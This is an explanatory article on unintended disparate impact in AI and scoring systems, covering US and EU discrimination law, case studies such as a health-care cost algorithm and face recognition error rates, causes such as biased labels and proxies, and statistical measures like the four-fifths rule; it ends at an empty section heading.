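# Preventing Unintended Disparate Impact in AI Systems

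## What unintended disparate impact means

Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a group of people caused by a rule or system that does not single the group out. The idea comes from US employment law, where courts first applied it to written tests and diploma requirements. It now matters for software that ranks job applicants, approves loans, flags welfare claims for investigation or picks patients for extra care. The harm can occur even if nobody who built the software intended it. For example, a company can leave sex out of the data used to train a hiring model and still find that the model rejects women at twice the rate of men. Where the law recognises disparate impact, it is unlawful only if the organisation responsible cannot justify it.

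The legally relevant groups share a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability that discrimination law forbids as a basis for adverse decisions. Responsibility can fall on the developer, which builds a system, or the deployer, which uses it on people. Sometimes one company is both.

### How a scoring system reaches a decision

Developers train a scoring model on records of past cases. In lending, each record contains features of the borrower (such as income, length of employment and earlier defaults) and a label. The label is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. Training produces a formula that predicts the label from the features. The formula then gives each new applicant a score, such as a 73% chance of repayment.

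To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the answer changes from no to yes. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) uses the example of bail, where a defendant's risk score is a prediction and releasing the defendant is a decision, and notes that even a fully automatic system contains a rule that turns one into the other. This rule matters for fairness because a decision that is fair at one threshold may not be fair at another, as *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) points out.

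Suppose a model scores 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 people score above 70 and 80 score above 50. In group B, 25 score above 70 and 72 score above 50. If the lender approves applicants who score above 70, the selection rate (the share of a group that receives the favourable decision) is 50% for A and 25% for B, so B's applicants succeed half as often. If the lender keeps the same model but lowers the threshold to 50, the rates are 80% and 72%, and B's applicants succeed nine-tenths as often.

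People also choose which decisions are available. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, observe that researchers usually treat a bail hearing as a choice between release and detention, although a court could also send text reminders of the hearing date or pay for transport. A fairness measure shows how evenly a system distributes the available decisions, so it cannot show whether better ones were left out.

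### Disparate treatment, statistical bias and exploitation

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. An employer that accepts applications from everyone but hires only white applicants is engaging in disparate treatment, even if it feels no hostility toward the others. Disparate impact can occur even when everyone is treated the same. For example, if a company requires everyone to apply through a website that doesn't work with screen readers, blind applicants who rely on them cannot apply.

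Statistical bias is a fault in the data or the estimate. Mitchell and colleagues use the term for a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. A lender, for instance, has repayment records only for the people it lent to, not for those it refused. Labels can also be wrong. Models of criminal risk usually use re-arrest as the measure of reoffending, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the records will make that group look more criminal than it is. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this label bias.

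Faults of this kind often cause disparate impact, but either can exist without the other, so better data can't remove every disparity. A model that overstates everybody's risk of default by the same amount is statistically biased but may harm no group more than another. A lifting test will fail more women than men even if its weighing machine is perfectly calibrated. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about crime data, which would still reflect the effects of unjust social conditions even if perfect measurement removed all statistical bias.

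Deliberate exploitation is distinct from unintended disparate impact. A lender that uses a model to find elderly people who are likely to misread a contract, and then sells them worse loans, intends the harm. So does an employer that adopts a neutral-looking rule to keep out a racial group, which is disparate treatment. Outsiders may find it hard to tell such a rule from an innocent one, which is one practical argument for a legal test that looks at effects and requires a reason for them.

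### *Griggs* and the three-step test

That legal test goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black employees to its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four departments that employed only whites. It then dropped the policy and required a high school diploma for any transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day the new federal ban on employment discrimination took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for jobs outside Labor. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

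These rules applied equally to everyone but affected Black and white people differently. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the ban, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two used at Duke Power. Neither pair of figures described Duke Power's own applicants. Courts now require a comparison with people who were qualified and available for the job, and a gap too large to put down to chance, as Bains, a civil rights lawyer, explains in a 2026 guide for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

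The company lost because it could not show that the requirements were related to the work. It had never seriously studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted performance, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. Chief Justice Burger accepted this but held that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" a requirement that holds back a minority group and does not measure ability to do the job. The ruling did not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and employers could still use tests that measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

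Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the statute on employment discrimination, in 1991. A claim now runs through three steps:

1. The person who complains identifies a particular practice and proves that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another procedure that would serve the employer's legitimate needs with a smaller disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

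US housing law has a similar test, although the federal government has since 2025 set out to abandon the doctrine wherever it can.

The European counterpart is indirect discrimination. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), it occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

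### Three kinds of harm

*Griggs* concerned a denied opportunity, and AI systems can deny opportunities in much the same way. Amazon trained a résumé-screening tool on ten years of past applications, and the tool learned to mark down résumés that mentioned a women's sports team or a women's college. The company scrapped it in 2017, according to Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, also by Bains. Bains would classify this case as disparate treatment because the software in effect sorted people by sex, even though Amazon did not expect it to. That reading is persuasive for a women's college, which reveals an applicant's sex almost directly, but it becomes less persuasive as the link between the input and the attribute weakens.

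A system can also work less well for one group even if it doesn't deny anyone anything. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial tools that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The tools were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but misclassified as many as 34% of darker-skinned women.

Demeaning portrayal is the hardest harm to count because it involves no decision, such as hiring or lending, from which to calculate a selection rate. Brookings cites research in which language models associated Muslims with terrorism, and described successful women as patient and empathetic but successful men as knowledgeable and intelligent. Such portrayals do harm by influencing what a very large number of readers believe about a group.

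### Hard cases

**A strength test for firefighters.** The Seventh Circuit's *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2024) shows how large a lawful disparity can be. Madison, Wisconsin, put candidates for its fire department through seven timed events. In 2014, four of the 28 women who took the test passed (14%), compared with 395 of 471 men (84%). The women's pass rate was about 0.17 times the men's, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for when a disparity warrants scrutiny. Catherine Erdman, already a firefighter in another city, failed the last event because she completed only 12 of the 16 required repetitions of pushing and pulling at a simulated ceiling with a hooked pole.

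The city argued that the court should look only at the pole event, which six of the seven women who reached it had passed. The judges refused, reasoning that if each event removes a few more women than men, the cumulative effect can be severe even when no single event looks suspicious. This reasoning is relevant to employers who combine a résumé screen, a recorded interview and a personality test. But it may not fully apply to them, because Title VII lets a complainant treat a process as one practice only if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and each of Madison's events tired candidates for the next.

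Erdman conceded that Madison's test was job related, so the case depended on whether a suitable alternative existed. Many departments use a test licensed by the firefighters' union, and Madison did not dispute on appeal that the union's test had a smaller disparate impact. Madison had known about that test since at least 2013 but kept its own. The city still won, because Erdman had to show that the weakest candidates to pass the union's test would be roughly as qualified as the weakest to pass Madison's, and she brought little evidence of that. Madison explained that its test made candidates stand 18 inches back from the ceiling they were pulling down because that is safer in a real fire. The Seventh Circuit expressed doubt about some of the trial judge's reasoning but upheld the result, partly because appeals courts defer to trial judges on facts.

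Madison hired all four women who passed the test but only thirteen men, so women who took the test were more likely to be hired than men who took it (14% against about 3%). The test had a disparate impact on women even though the whole hiring process did not, so it matters to name the practice being assessed before calculating anything.

The Pennsylvania State Police fared worse with a similar fitness test for recruits. They paid $2.2 million in 2021 to settle a federal suit over it, according to PELRAS's *7th Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Firefighter Physical Testing* (2024). The dispute was again over alternatives, which the government alleged would have served the police as well with less harm to women. The settlement did not establish who was right.

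*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model has no access to race but learns that people in certain census tracts default more often. Because US housing is segregated, the tract is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Deleting the race column does not help much. *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (Cofone) argues that blocking protected attributes rarely protects a group, since other inputs take their place.

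A lending model that uses postcodes has a disparate impact if it refuses one racial group more often. Using postcodes is disparate treatment if the lender chose them to exclude that group. The lender's best defence is that postcodes help to predict default, and the best reply is that a model without them, perhaps one that looks at an applicant's own cash flow, would predict about as well. An accurate model can therefore still be challenged. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warn that the useful regularities a model finds may be existing patterns of exclusion.

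Suppose a voice assistant that plays music and sets timers fails far more often for speakers of a dialect common in one ethnic group. The assistant doesn't select or reject anyone, but the harm still fits the definition because it falls disproportionately on a group that the product does not single out. Whether a court could act depends on the jurisdiction. The United States has no general federal ban on disparate impact in the sale of goods and services. The EU directive covers goods and services available to the public, so a user there could at least argue indirect discrimination. If an employer used the same speech recognition to score job interviews, the errors would deny these speakers job opportunities, and Title VII would apply.

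**A developer who knows.** A developer tests a hiring model, finds that it selects Black applicants at 60% of the rate for white applicants, and releases it anyway. What the developer had in mind could be any of the following:

- Intention: the developer wants fewer Black applicants to succeed, and releases the model for that reason.
- Knowledge: the developer would prefer a smaller gap but accepts this one in order to launch on time.
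- Negligence would be a different story, in which the developer never ran the test, although a careful one would have, and so never learned of the gap.

US constitutional law distinguishes intending a disparity from knowing about it. Banks and colleagues cite *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), in which the Supreme Court treated a prosecutor's reason for excluding jurors as race neutral even though it might well exclude Latino jurors disproportionately. Bains adds that when a company knows of a disparity and carries on, a court may be able to infer that the company intends it. This is compatible with *Hernandez* because knowledge can be evidence of intention without being the same thing. The distinction matters under Title VII, where business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination.

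In a disparate impact claim, by contrast, the complainant need not prove any of these states of mind. An employer that never tested its model faces the same questions about necessity as one that found a disparity and did nothing. Knowledge matters mainly at the last stage, when the complainant must show that the employer refused an alternative, and Madison's victory shows that an employer can know of an alternative and still win. So "unintended" describes a developer's purpose more than its knowledge. A disparity that a company has measured and tolerated is no longer accidental, but it is still unintended if the company did not want it.

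Preventing such disparities takes five steps, in this order: diagnose, measure, reduce, record and monitor.

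## How systems come to disadvantage groups without anyone intending it

Diagnosing a disparity means finding which part of a system produces it, and most of the possible causes are in place before training begins. The usual list goes back to "Big Data's Disparate Impact", which Barocas and Selbst described to the EEOC as an explanation of why data-driven decisions can discriminate unintentionally. The article covers the choice of label, the training data, the choice of inputs, and proxies. Language models add another cause, because they learn from text that nobody wrote as a record of decisions.

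### The wrong label

Developers often have no record of what they care about, so they train on something easier to record. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), a set of lecture slides, warns that the proper target is frequently not obvious and that whoever builds the model must define it.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the following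 year, on the assumption that people who will cost more need more care.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Yet the cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients.

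Both findings hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 per year with the number of chronic conditions held constant. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to getting care, including limited transport, the demands of work and child care, and lower trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates Black patients' need for care.

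To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, again leaving out race, and varied only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
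| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the group. But it also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital whose main aim is to save money.

The study's best-known figure is larger and comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of patients above that cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which isn't available in advance, so the experiment with labels is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

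The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Human review had done much less to reduce the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the hospital's programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

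Before training, a developer can look for a better measure of the real target than the label, even if it covers only a sample of people. The developer can then check whether the label differs between groups for people who are equal on that measure. In the hospital's data, this comparison gives the $1,801 gap, which ordinary accuracy tests would have missed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. For hospital models, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* tells developers to ask whether the prediction target properly represents patients' outcomes or needs. An employer whose label is a supervisor's rating could check whether people from different groups with equal sales get equal ratings.

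### Thin or unrepresentative data

Training usually minimises average error, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. In an extreme example from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), a system trained on images of only one Black person would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual, and would not learn to tell Black people apart.

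*Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of gender classification tools, made this problem widely known. The error rates it reported are now out of date. According to the Federation, Microsoft rebalanced the data for its tested tool, which quickly became much more accurate on Black women.

Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person, and its error rates still differ widely between groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the main public tests. In its March 2025 results, the top-performing algorithm wrongly matched two different West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons. For Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, the figure was about one in 15,000. Across the ten best algorithms, the false-match rate averaged 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for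 men. The rate of failing to match two photographs of the same person varied much less.

Small false-match rates can still matter because a search makes many comparisons. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, describes a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. With a false-match rate of one in a million, the casino gets about five false alarms a day. If all the visitors and known cheats belonged to a group with 23 times that rate, it would get about 115. By the Federation's count in March 2026, false matches had contributed to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people.

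These ratios need careful interpretation because NIST uses country of birth in place of ethnicity, its estimates for narrow groups are noisy, and wrongly labelled visa photographs can look like false matches. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is about 1.5-fold. A vendor has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's photographs are much cleaner than surveillance images, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the gap in police work.

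Face recognition searches can also produce more false alarms for a group with more people in the database, because each additional face is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which searches for East Asian women produced false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false alarms rise in proportion to those numbers, the difference in group size explains a factor of about 3.4, and the algorithm's difficulty in telling East Asian women's faces apart would account for most of the remaining gap.

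Sources disagree about how much of that difficulty comes from training data. Grother reports that some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that developers' choices matter. But the Federation describes experiments in which balanced data did not produce equal accuracy. One dataset contained equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that cameras also contribute, because under-exposure of dark skin causes missed matches.

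Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the standard account on seven datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and medical images. In some runs they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but kept it in the test data, and in others they changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people from the training data did less damage than the literature had led them to expect, while the combination of biased labels and proxies could do far more. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on one group works for another as long as the inputs predict the outcome in the same way for both. When they don't, as may happen with faces, leaving a group out of the training data does more damage.

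A developer should therefore begin by counting the people in each group and comparing the counts with the population on which the deployer will use the system. The counts should cover combinations of attributes, such as race and sex. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reported that a test of the face search used by British police found false-positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The last figure combined 0.4% for Black men with 9.9% for Black women. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the problem arose in a limited set of circumstances and that the government has bought a replacement. According to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), the new algorithm has settings at which it is highly accurate with no significant demographic variation. After counting, the developer should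 also compare image quality and labelling errors between groups.

### Proxies

Suppose a company trains a model on its past decisions about 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Its managers hired 60% of group A and 30% of group B without considering where applicants lived. But 400 of the group A applicants live in the north of the city, and 400 of the group B applicants live in the south. The developer deletes the group column from the training data but keeps the district column.

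In the north, the managers hired 240 of the 400 A applicants and 30 of the 100 B applicants, or 54% overall. In the south, they hired 60 of the 100 A applicants and 120 of the 400 B applicants, or 36% overall. If the model, which doesn't have the group column, selects everyone whose predicted chance of being hired is above 50%, it selects every applicant in the north and none in the south. The selection rate is then 80% for A and 20% for B. The managers had hired B applicants at half the rate of A applicants, and the model selects them at a quarter of the rate. Keeping the group column would have made the disparity worse, because the model would have selected every A applicant and no B applicants.

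District predicts the managers' decisions here only because it reveals the applicant's group. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), the US Federal Reserve uses the word "proxy" only for inputs of this kind. Most real inputs are mixed, like a postcode that both reveals race and helps to predict default. The same paper distinguishes single inputs that reveal a person's group from sets of inputs that reveal it only in combination. A developer who checks columns one at a time can miss the second kind.

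Ceccon and colleagues test whether inputs reveal the protected attribute in combination by training a second model to predict it from all the remaining inputs. They measure how often this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 means that the inputs carry no usable information about the group, and 1 means that they reveal it completely. In the hiring example, district alone scores 0.8, counting ties as half.

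It is harder to decide what to do about a high score. A developer can delete every input that is strongly correlated with the attribute, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression, but this may also remove useful information. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious point at which a correlation becomes worrying, or at which an input is relevant enough to keep anyway.

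Deleting the protected attribute can even make a disparity worse. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and its records look like this:

| Credit record | Group A applicants | A's repayment rate | Group B applicants | B's repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 600 | 90% | 30 | 90% |
| Short history | 120 | 60% | 120 | 85% |
| Past default | 80 | 40% | 50 | 40% |

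Many people in group B might be recent immigrants, whose short credit histories reflect when they arrived and are weak evidence of how they handle money. A model that uses group membership approves applicants from A with long histories and applicants from B with either long or short ones, selecting 75% of each group. Without the group column, the model can use only the overall repayment rate for people with short histories, which is 72.5%, and it refuses them all. B's selection rate falls to 15% while A's stays at 75%, although 102 of the 120 people newly refused would have repaid.

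Cofone describes the resulting paradox, in which a developer must ignore the attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. Ignoring it is sometimes the right remedy. Doctors long judged lung function with formulas that assumed a lower normal capacity for Black patients, so a damaged lung could be judged healthy. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* recounts that in 2023 a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided that these judgments should not use race, to reduce missed diagnoses among Black patients. The right remedy depends on whether the difference between groups is a fact about the outcome or an error in the assumptions. The lender's records showed a real difference in what a short history means, while the lung formulas assumed that a difference in average readings was healthy.

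### Inputs that predict less well for one group

An input can be recorded accurately for everyone and still be a weaker predictor for some people than for others. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would do a job well. A test classifies 90% of group A correctly but only 70% of group B, perhaps because its wording confuses people who learned the language as adults. Half of each group passes, so the selection rates are equal, but the test rejects 30% of group B's capable applicants and only 10% of group A's.

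The selection rates can differ too. Someone in A who passes the test has a 90% chance of doing the job well, and someone in B who passes has a 70% chance. If the model can infer group membership from proxies and the employer requires a 75% chance, the model selects half of A and nobody from B, although the groups are equally capable. Collecting more records from B would only confirm that the test predicts B's ability poorly, so the employer needs a better test.

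Medical records contain less information about people who rarely see a doctor. The checklist for hospital models describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these is relevant to preventing strokes, but they are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who use little.

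Before training, a developer can measure how strongly each input predicts the label within each group and how often its value is missing. If either measure differs greatly between groups, the developer has reason to look for another input, such as cash flow for applicants with short credit histories. This check can miss a problem if the label is biased, because an input that predicts the bias may appear to predict equally well for all groups.

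### Associations in language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. If that text refers to engineers as "he" four times out of five, training rewards the model for predicting "he", and that pattern influences what it writes about an engineer whose sex is unknown. Researchers knew of the problem before today's chatbots. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan as evidence that language software picks up gendered patterns.

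These associations can affect decisions when an employer asks a model to rank résumés. Removing names may not help, because other details can be proxies for group membership, as women's colleges were for gender in Amazon's tool.

Developers usually train a model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which can shift the associations it learned from its original text. If raters score the same cover letter slightly higher under one name than under another, the model can learn their preference. Training a model to avoid prejudiced statements may change what it says about groups without changing how it scores their résumés, or it may overcorrect and make the model favour the group that the original text disparaged. The direction of the gap is therefore hard to predict, and developers have to measure it with paired tests, which submit the same case twice and change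 only a cue such as the name.

Nobody can read all the text used in the first stage of training, but a developer can count how often it links particular groups with particular jobs or crimes. The data for later training is small enough to check more directly. The developer can swap the names in a sample of examples, have new raters rate them, and see whether the ratings change.

### Disparities a system creates and disparities it passes on

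Like the lifting test that more women than men fail, a perfectly accurate credit model can pass on an existing disparity. For instance, employers may underpay one group, whose members then have more trouble repaying loans. A face recognition system that mistakes West African women for one another creates a new disparity, because every pair of photographs has a correct answer and the system gets it wrong more often for these women.

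The remedy depends on whether a system creates a disparity or passes on an existing one. If the system creates it, correcting the label, the data or the inputs can make the system both fairer and more accurate. If the system passes it on, more accurate prediction may reproduce the disparity more faithfully. The deployer then has to change how it uses predictions, for example by moving the threshold or offering a smaller loan instead of refusing one. The deployer may also be unable to change the underlying cause.

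In practice, it is hard to tell whether a system passes on a disparity or creates one. As a forecast of cost, the hospital algorithm passed one on, because it accurately predicted an existing gap in spending. But it created a disparity as a guide to who needed care, because it gave sicker Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. Which description is right depends on what the system is for, and the hospital wanted both to save money and to help the sick. Some researchers avoid the question. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, for example, counts any difference in a model's results or performance that may lead to unequal allocation or outcomes as algorithmic bias, whatever its origin.

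Past decisions can also distort the data used to train a model. If a lender charged one group higher interest, the larger payments may have caused some of the defaults that its records attribute to the borrowers themselves. Predictions from a model trained on those records can then be used to justify high rates again, causing more defaults in a feedback loop.

A developer can measure how much a choice contributes to a disparity by changing that choice and holding everything else fixed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the label. This method cannot explain differences that existed before the data was collected. Black patients in the study had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients. A better label can direct more care to Black patients, but it does not show why they were sicker.

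## Measuring disparities in outcomes and errors

Developers can measure a disparity by comparing how often each group receives the favourable decision, which takes only a record of the decisions. They can also compare how often the system is wrong about each group, but for that they need to know the right answers. The same system can look worse for one group on the first comparison and worse for the other group on the second. In an invented example, a company uses a model to screen applicants for one job. It shortlists 900 of the 3,000 applicants from group A and 420 of the 2,000 from group B.

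### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is 30% for group A and 21% for group B. Dividing B's rate by A's gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers on rules that federal agencies adopted in 1978, describes the calculation in four steps: find each group's selection rate, identify the highest, divide the others by it, and check whether any result is below four-fifths. The agency has since moved to rescind the rules, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported, but employers, lenders and researchers still use the calculation.

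To reach four-fifths of A's selection rate, B would need a rate of 24%, or 480 people, which is 60 more than it has now. Equal rates would take another 120 people from B. Both figures assume the company can lengthen its shortlist. If it has only 1,320 places, it would have to move 40 of them from A to B to meet the four-fifths threshold, giving rates of 28.7% for A and 23% for B.

Each group's selection rate is compared with that of the group with the highest rate, which need not be the largest group. If a small group C had a selection rate of 40%, the ratio would be 0.53 for B and 0.75 for A, so A would fall below 0.8 as well. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticise a definition common in computer science that misses such cases because it always puts the majority group in the denominator. They also object to calling the ratio "disparate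 impact", because a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find against an employer. Even so, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found that the four-fifths rule strongly influences how vendors build and test hiring software.

### Could the gap be chance?

A ratio takes no account of how many people it describes. The usual check is the two-proportion z statistic, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

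z = (rate A − rate B) / √[s(1 − s)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

In this formula, s is the overall selection rate, and nA and nB are the numbers of applicants in groups A and B. In the example, s is 26.4%, the denominator is about 1.27 percentage points, and the gap is 9 points, so z is about 7.1. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because a gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

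The ratio and the z statistic can give opposite answers when the numbers are very small or very large:

| Shortlisted from A | Shortlisted from B | Adverse impact ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 0.67 | 0.32 to 1.38 | 1.1 |
| 900 of 3,000 | 420 of 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.77 | 7.1 |
| 18,000 of 60,000 | 11,640 of 40,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 3.1 |

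The smallest employer has the worst ratio, but its data are compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for B to a clear advantage. The largest employer has almost equal rates, yet its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relied on the ratio because even minor differences become statistically significant with thousands of applicants.

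The federal agencies preferred the ratio because a significance test on a small employer's data will usually miss a real disparity. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, a test on 60 and 40 applicants would detect the gap only about one time in five, so small employers would nearly always pass. To avoid pursuing flukes, the EEOC suggests asking whether one different decision would reverse the result. Its example is an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would make the Black rate higher than the white rate. The 18-of-60 employer would have to change three decisions before B had the higher rate, so it fails this check even though its z statistic is low. The sensible response is to collect more data, and the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the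 same procedure elsewhere.

Courts generally give significance tests more weight than the ratio, according to Watkins and colleagues. A developer can use both, because the confidence interval in the table shows the size of the disparity and how uncertain it is. For the hiring screen, the whole interval is below 0.8.

### Practical significance

A difference is practically significant if it is large enough to matter, whatever its z statistic. This is hard to judge in the 0.97 case. Shortlisting B at A's rate would have added 360 people from B, twice the 180 that equal rates would add in the main example, but it would have raised each B applicant's chance of being shortlisted by less than one percentage point.

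US authorities have disagreed about whether the law requires practical significance. Under the regulation published by the EEOC (2024), a ratio above four-fifths may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit held that a hair test for drugs had a disparate impact on Black police officers, although pass rates differed by only about one percentage point. The city wanted the court to require practical significance as well. According to two lawyers, Maatman and Riley (2014), the court refused because, once it had rejected the four-fifths rule, no statute, regulation or case offered another threshold. Small disparities are also hard to prove without large samples, and an employer can still defend a test that is related to the job.

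The court rejected the four-fifths rule because it can miss a large disparity when nearly everyone passes. Courthouse News reported that the judges imagined a force of 500 Black and 1,200 white officers that dismissed 90 of the Black officers and none of the white ones. The retention rates would be 82% and 100%, so the dismissals would satisfy the rule.

Comparing rejection rates avoids this problem. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that refuses anyone with an arrest record, which would exclude 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be excluded, and the agency would treat this as adverse impact. When most people fail a screen, however, comparing rejection rates makes the gap look small. In the hiring example, the rejection rates are 79% and 70%, a ratio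 of only 1.13. In both cases, comparing the rarer outcome is more informative.

### Differences in scores

As the loan example showed, selection rates also depend on the threshold. A standardised mean difference avoids this by comparing the scores themselves. It is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group. If the hiring model's scores average 60 in A and 55.8 in B, with a standard deviation of 15, the standardised mean difference is 0.28. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a threshold that admits 30% of A will admit 21% of B, as in the example.

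With the same scores, the ratio would be 0.54 if 5% of A passed the threshold and 0.89 if 80% did. The company could therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule by lowering its threshold, without changing how the model ranks people.

US lenders use this measure alongside the ratio, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 35 people involved in checking credit models for discrimination, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Most firms look for differences that are both statistically and practically significant, but they set their own cutoffs. One lawyer complained that regulators had given "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on which measures to use.

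Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reports a standardised mean difference of 0.60 between Black and white defendants' scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The figure for a tool used in federal probation was 0.34. She also calculates that the two groups' COMPAS score distributions have a non-overlap of 24.5%. At any threshold a court chooses, the share of defendants above it therefore cannot differ between the groups by more than 24.5 percentage points.

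### Who belongs in the comparison

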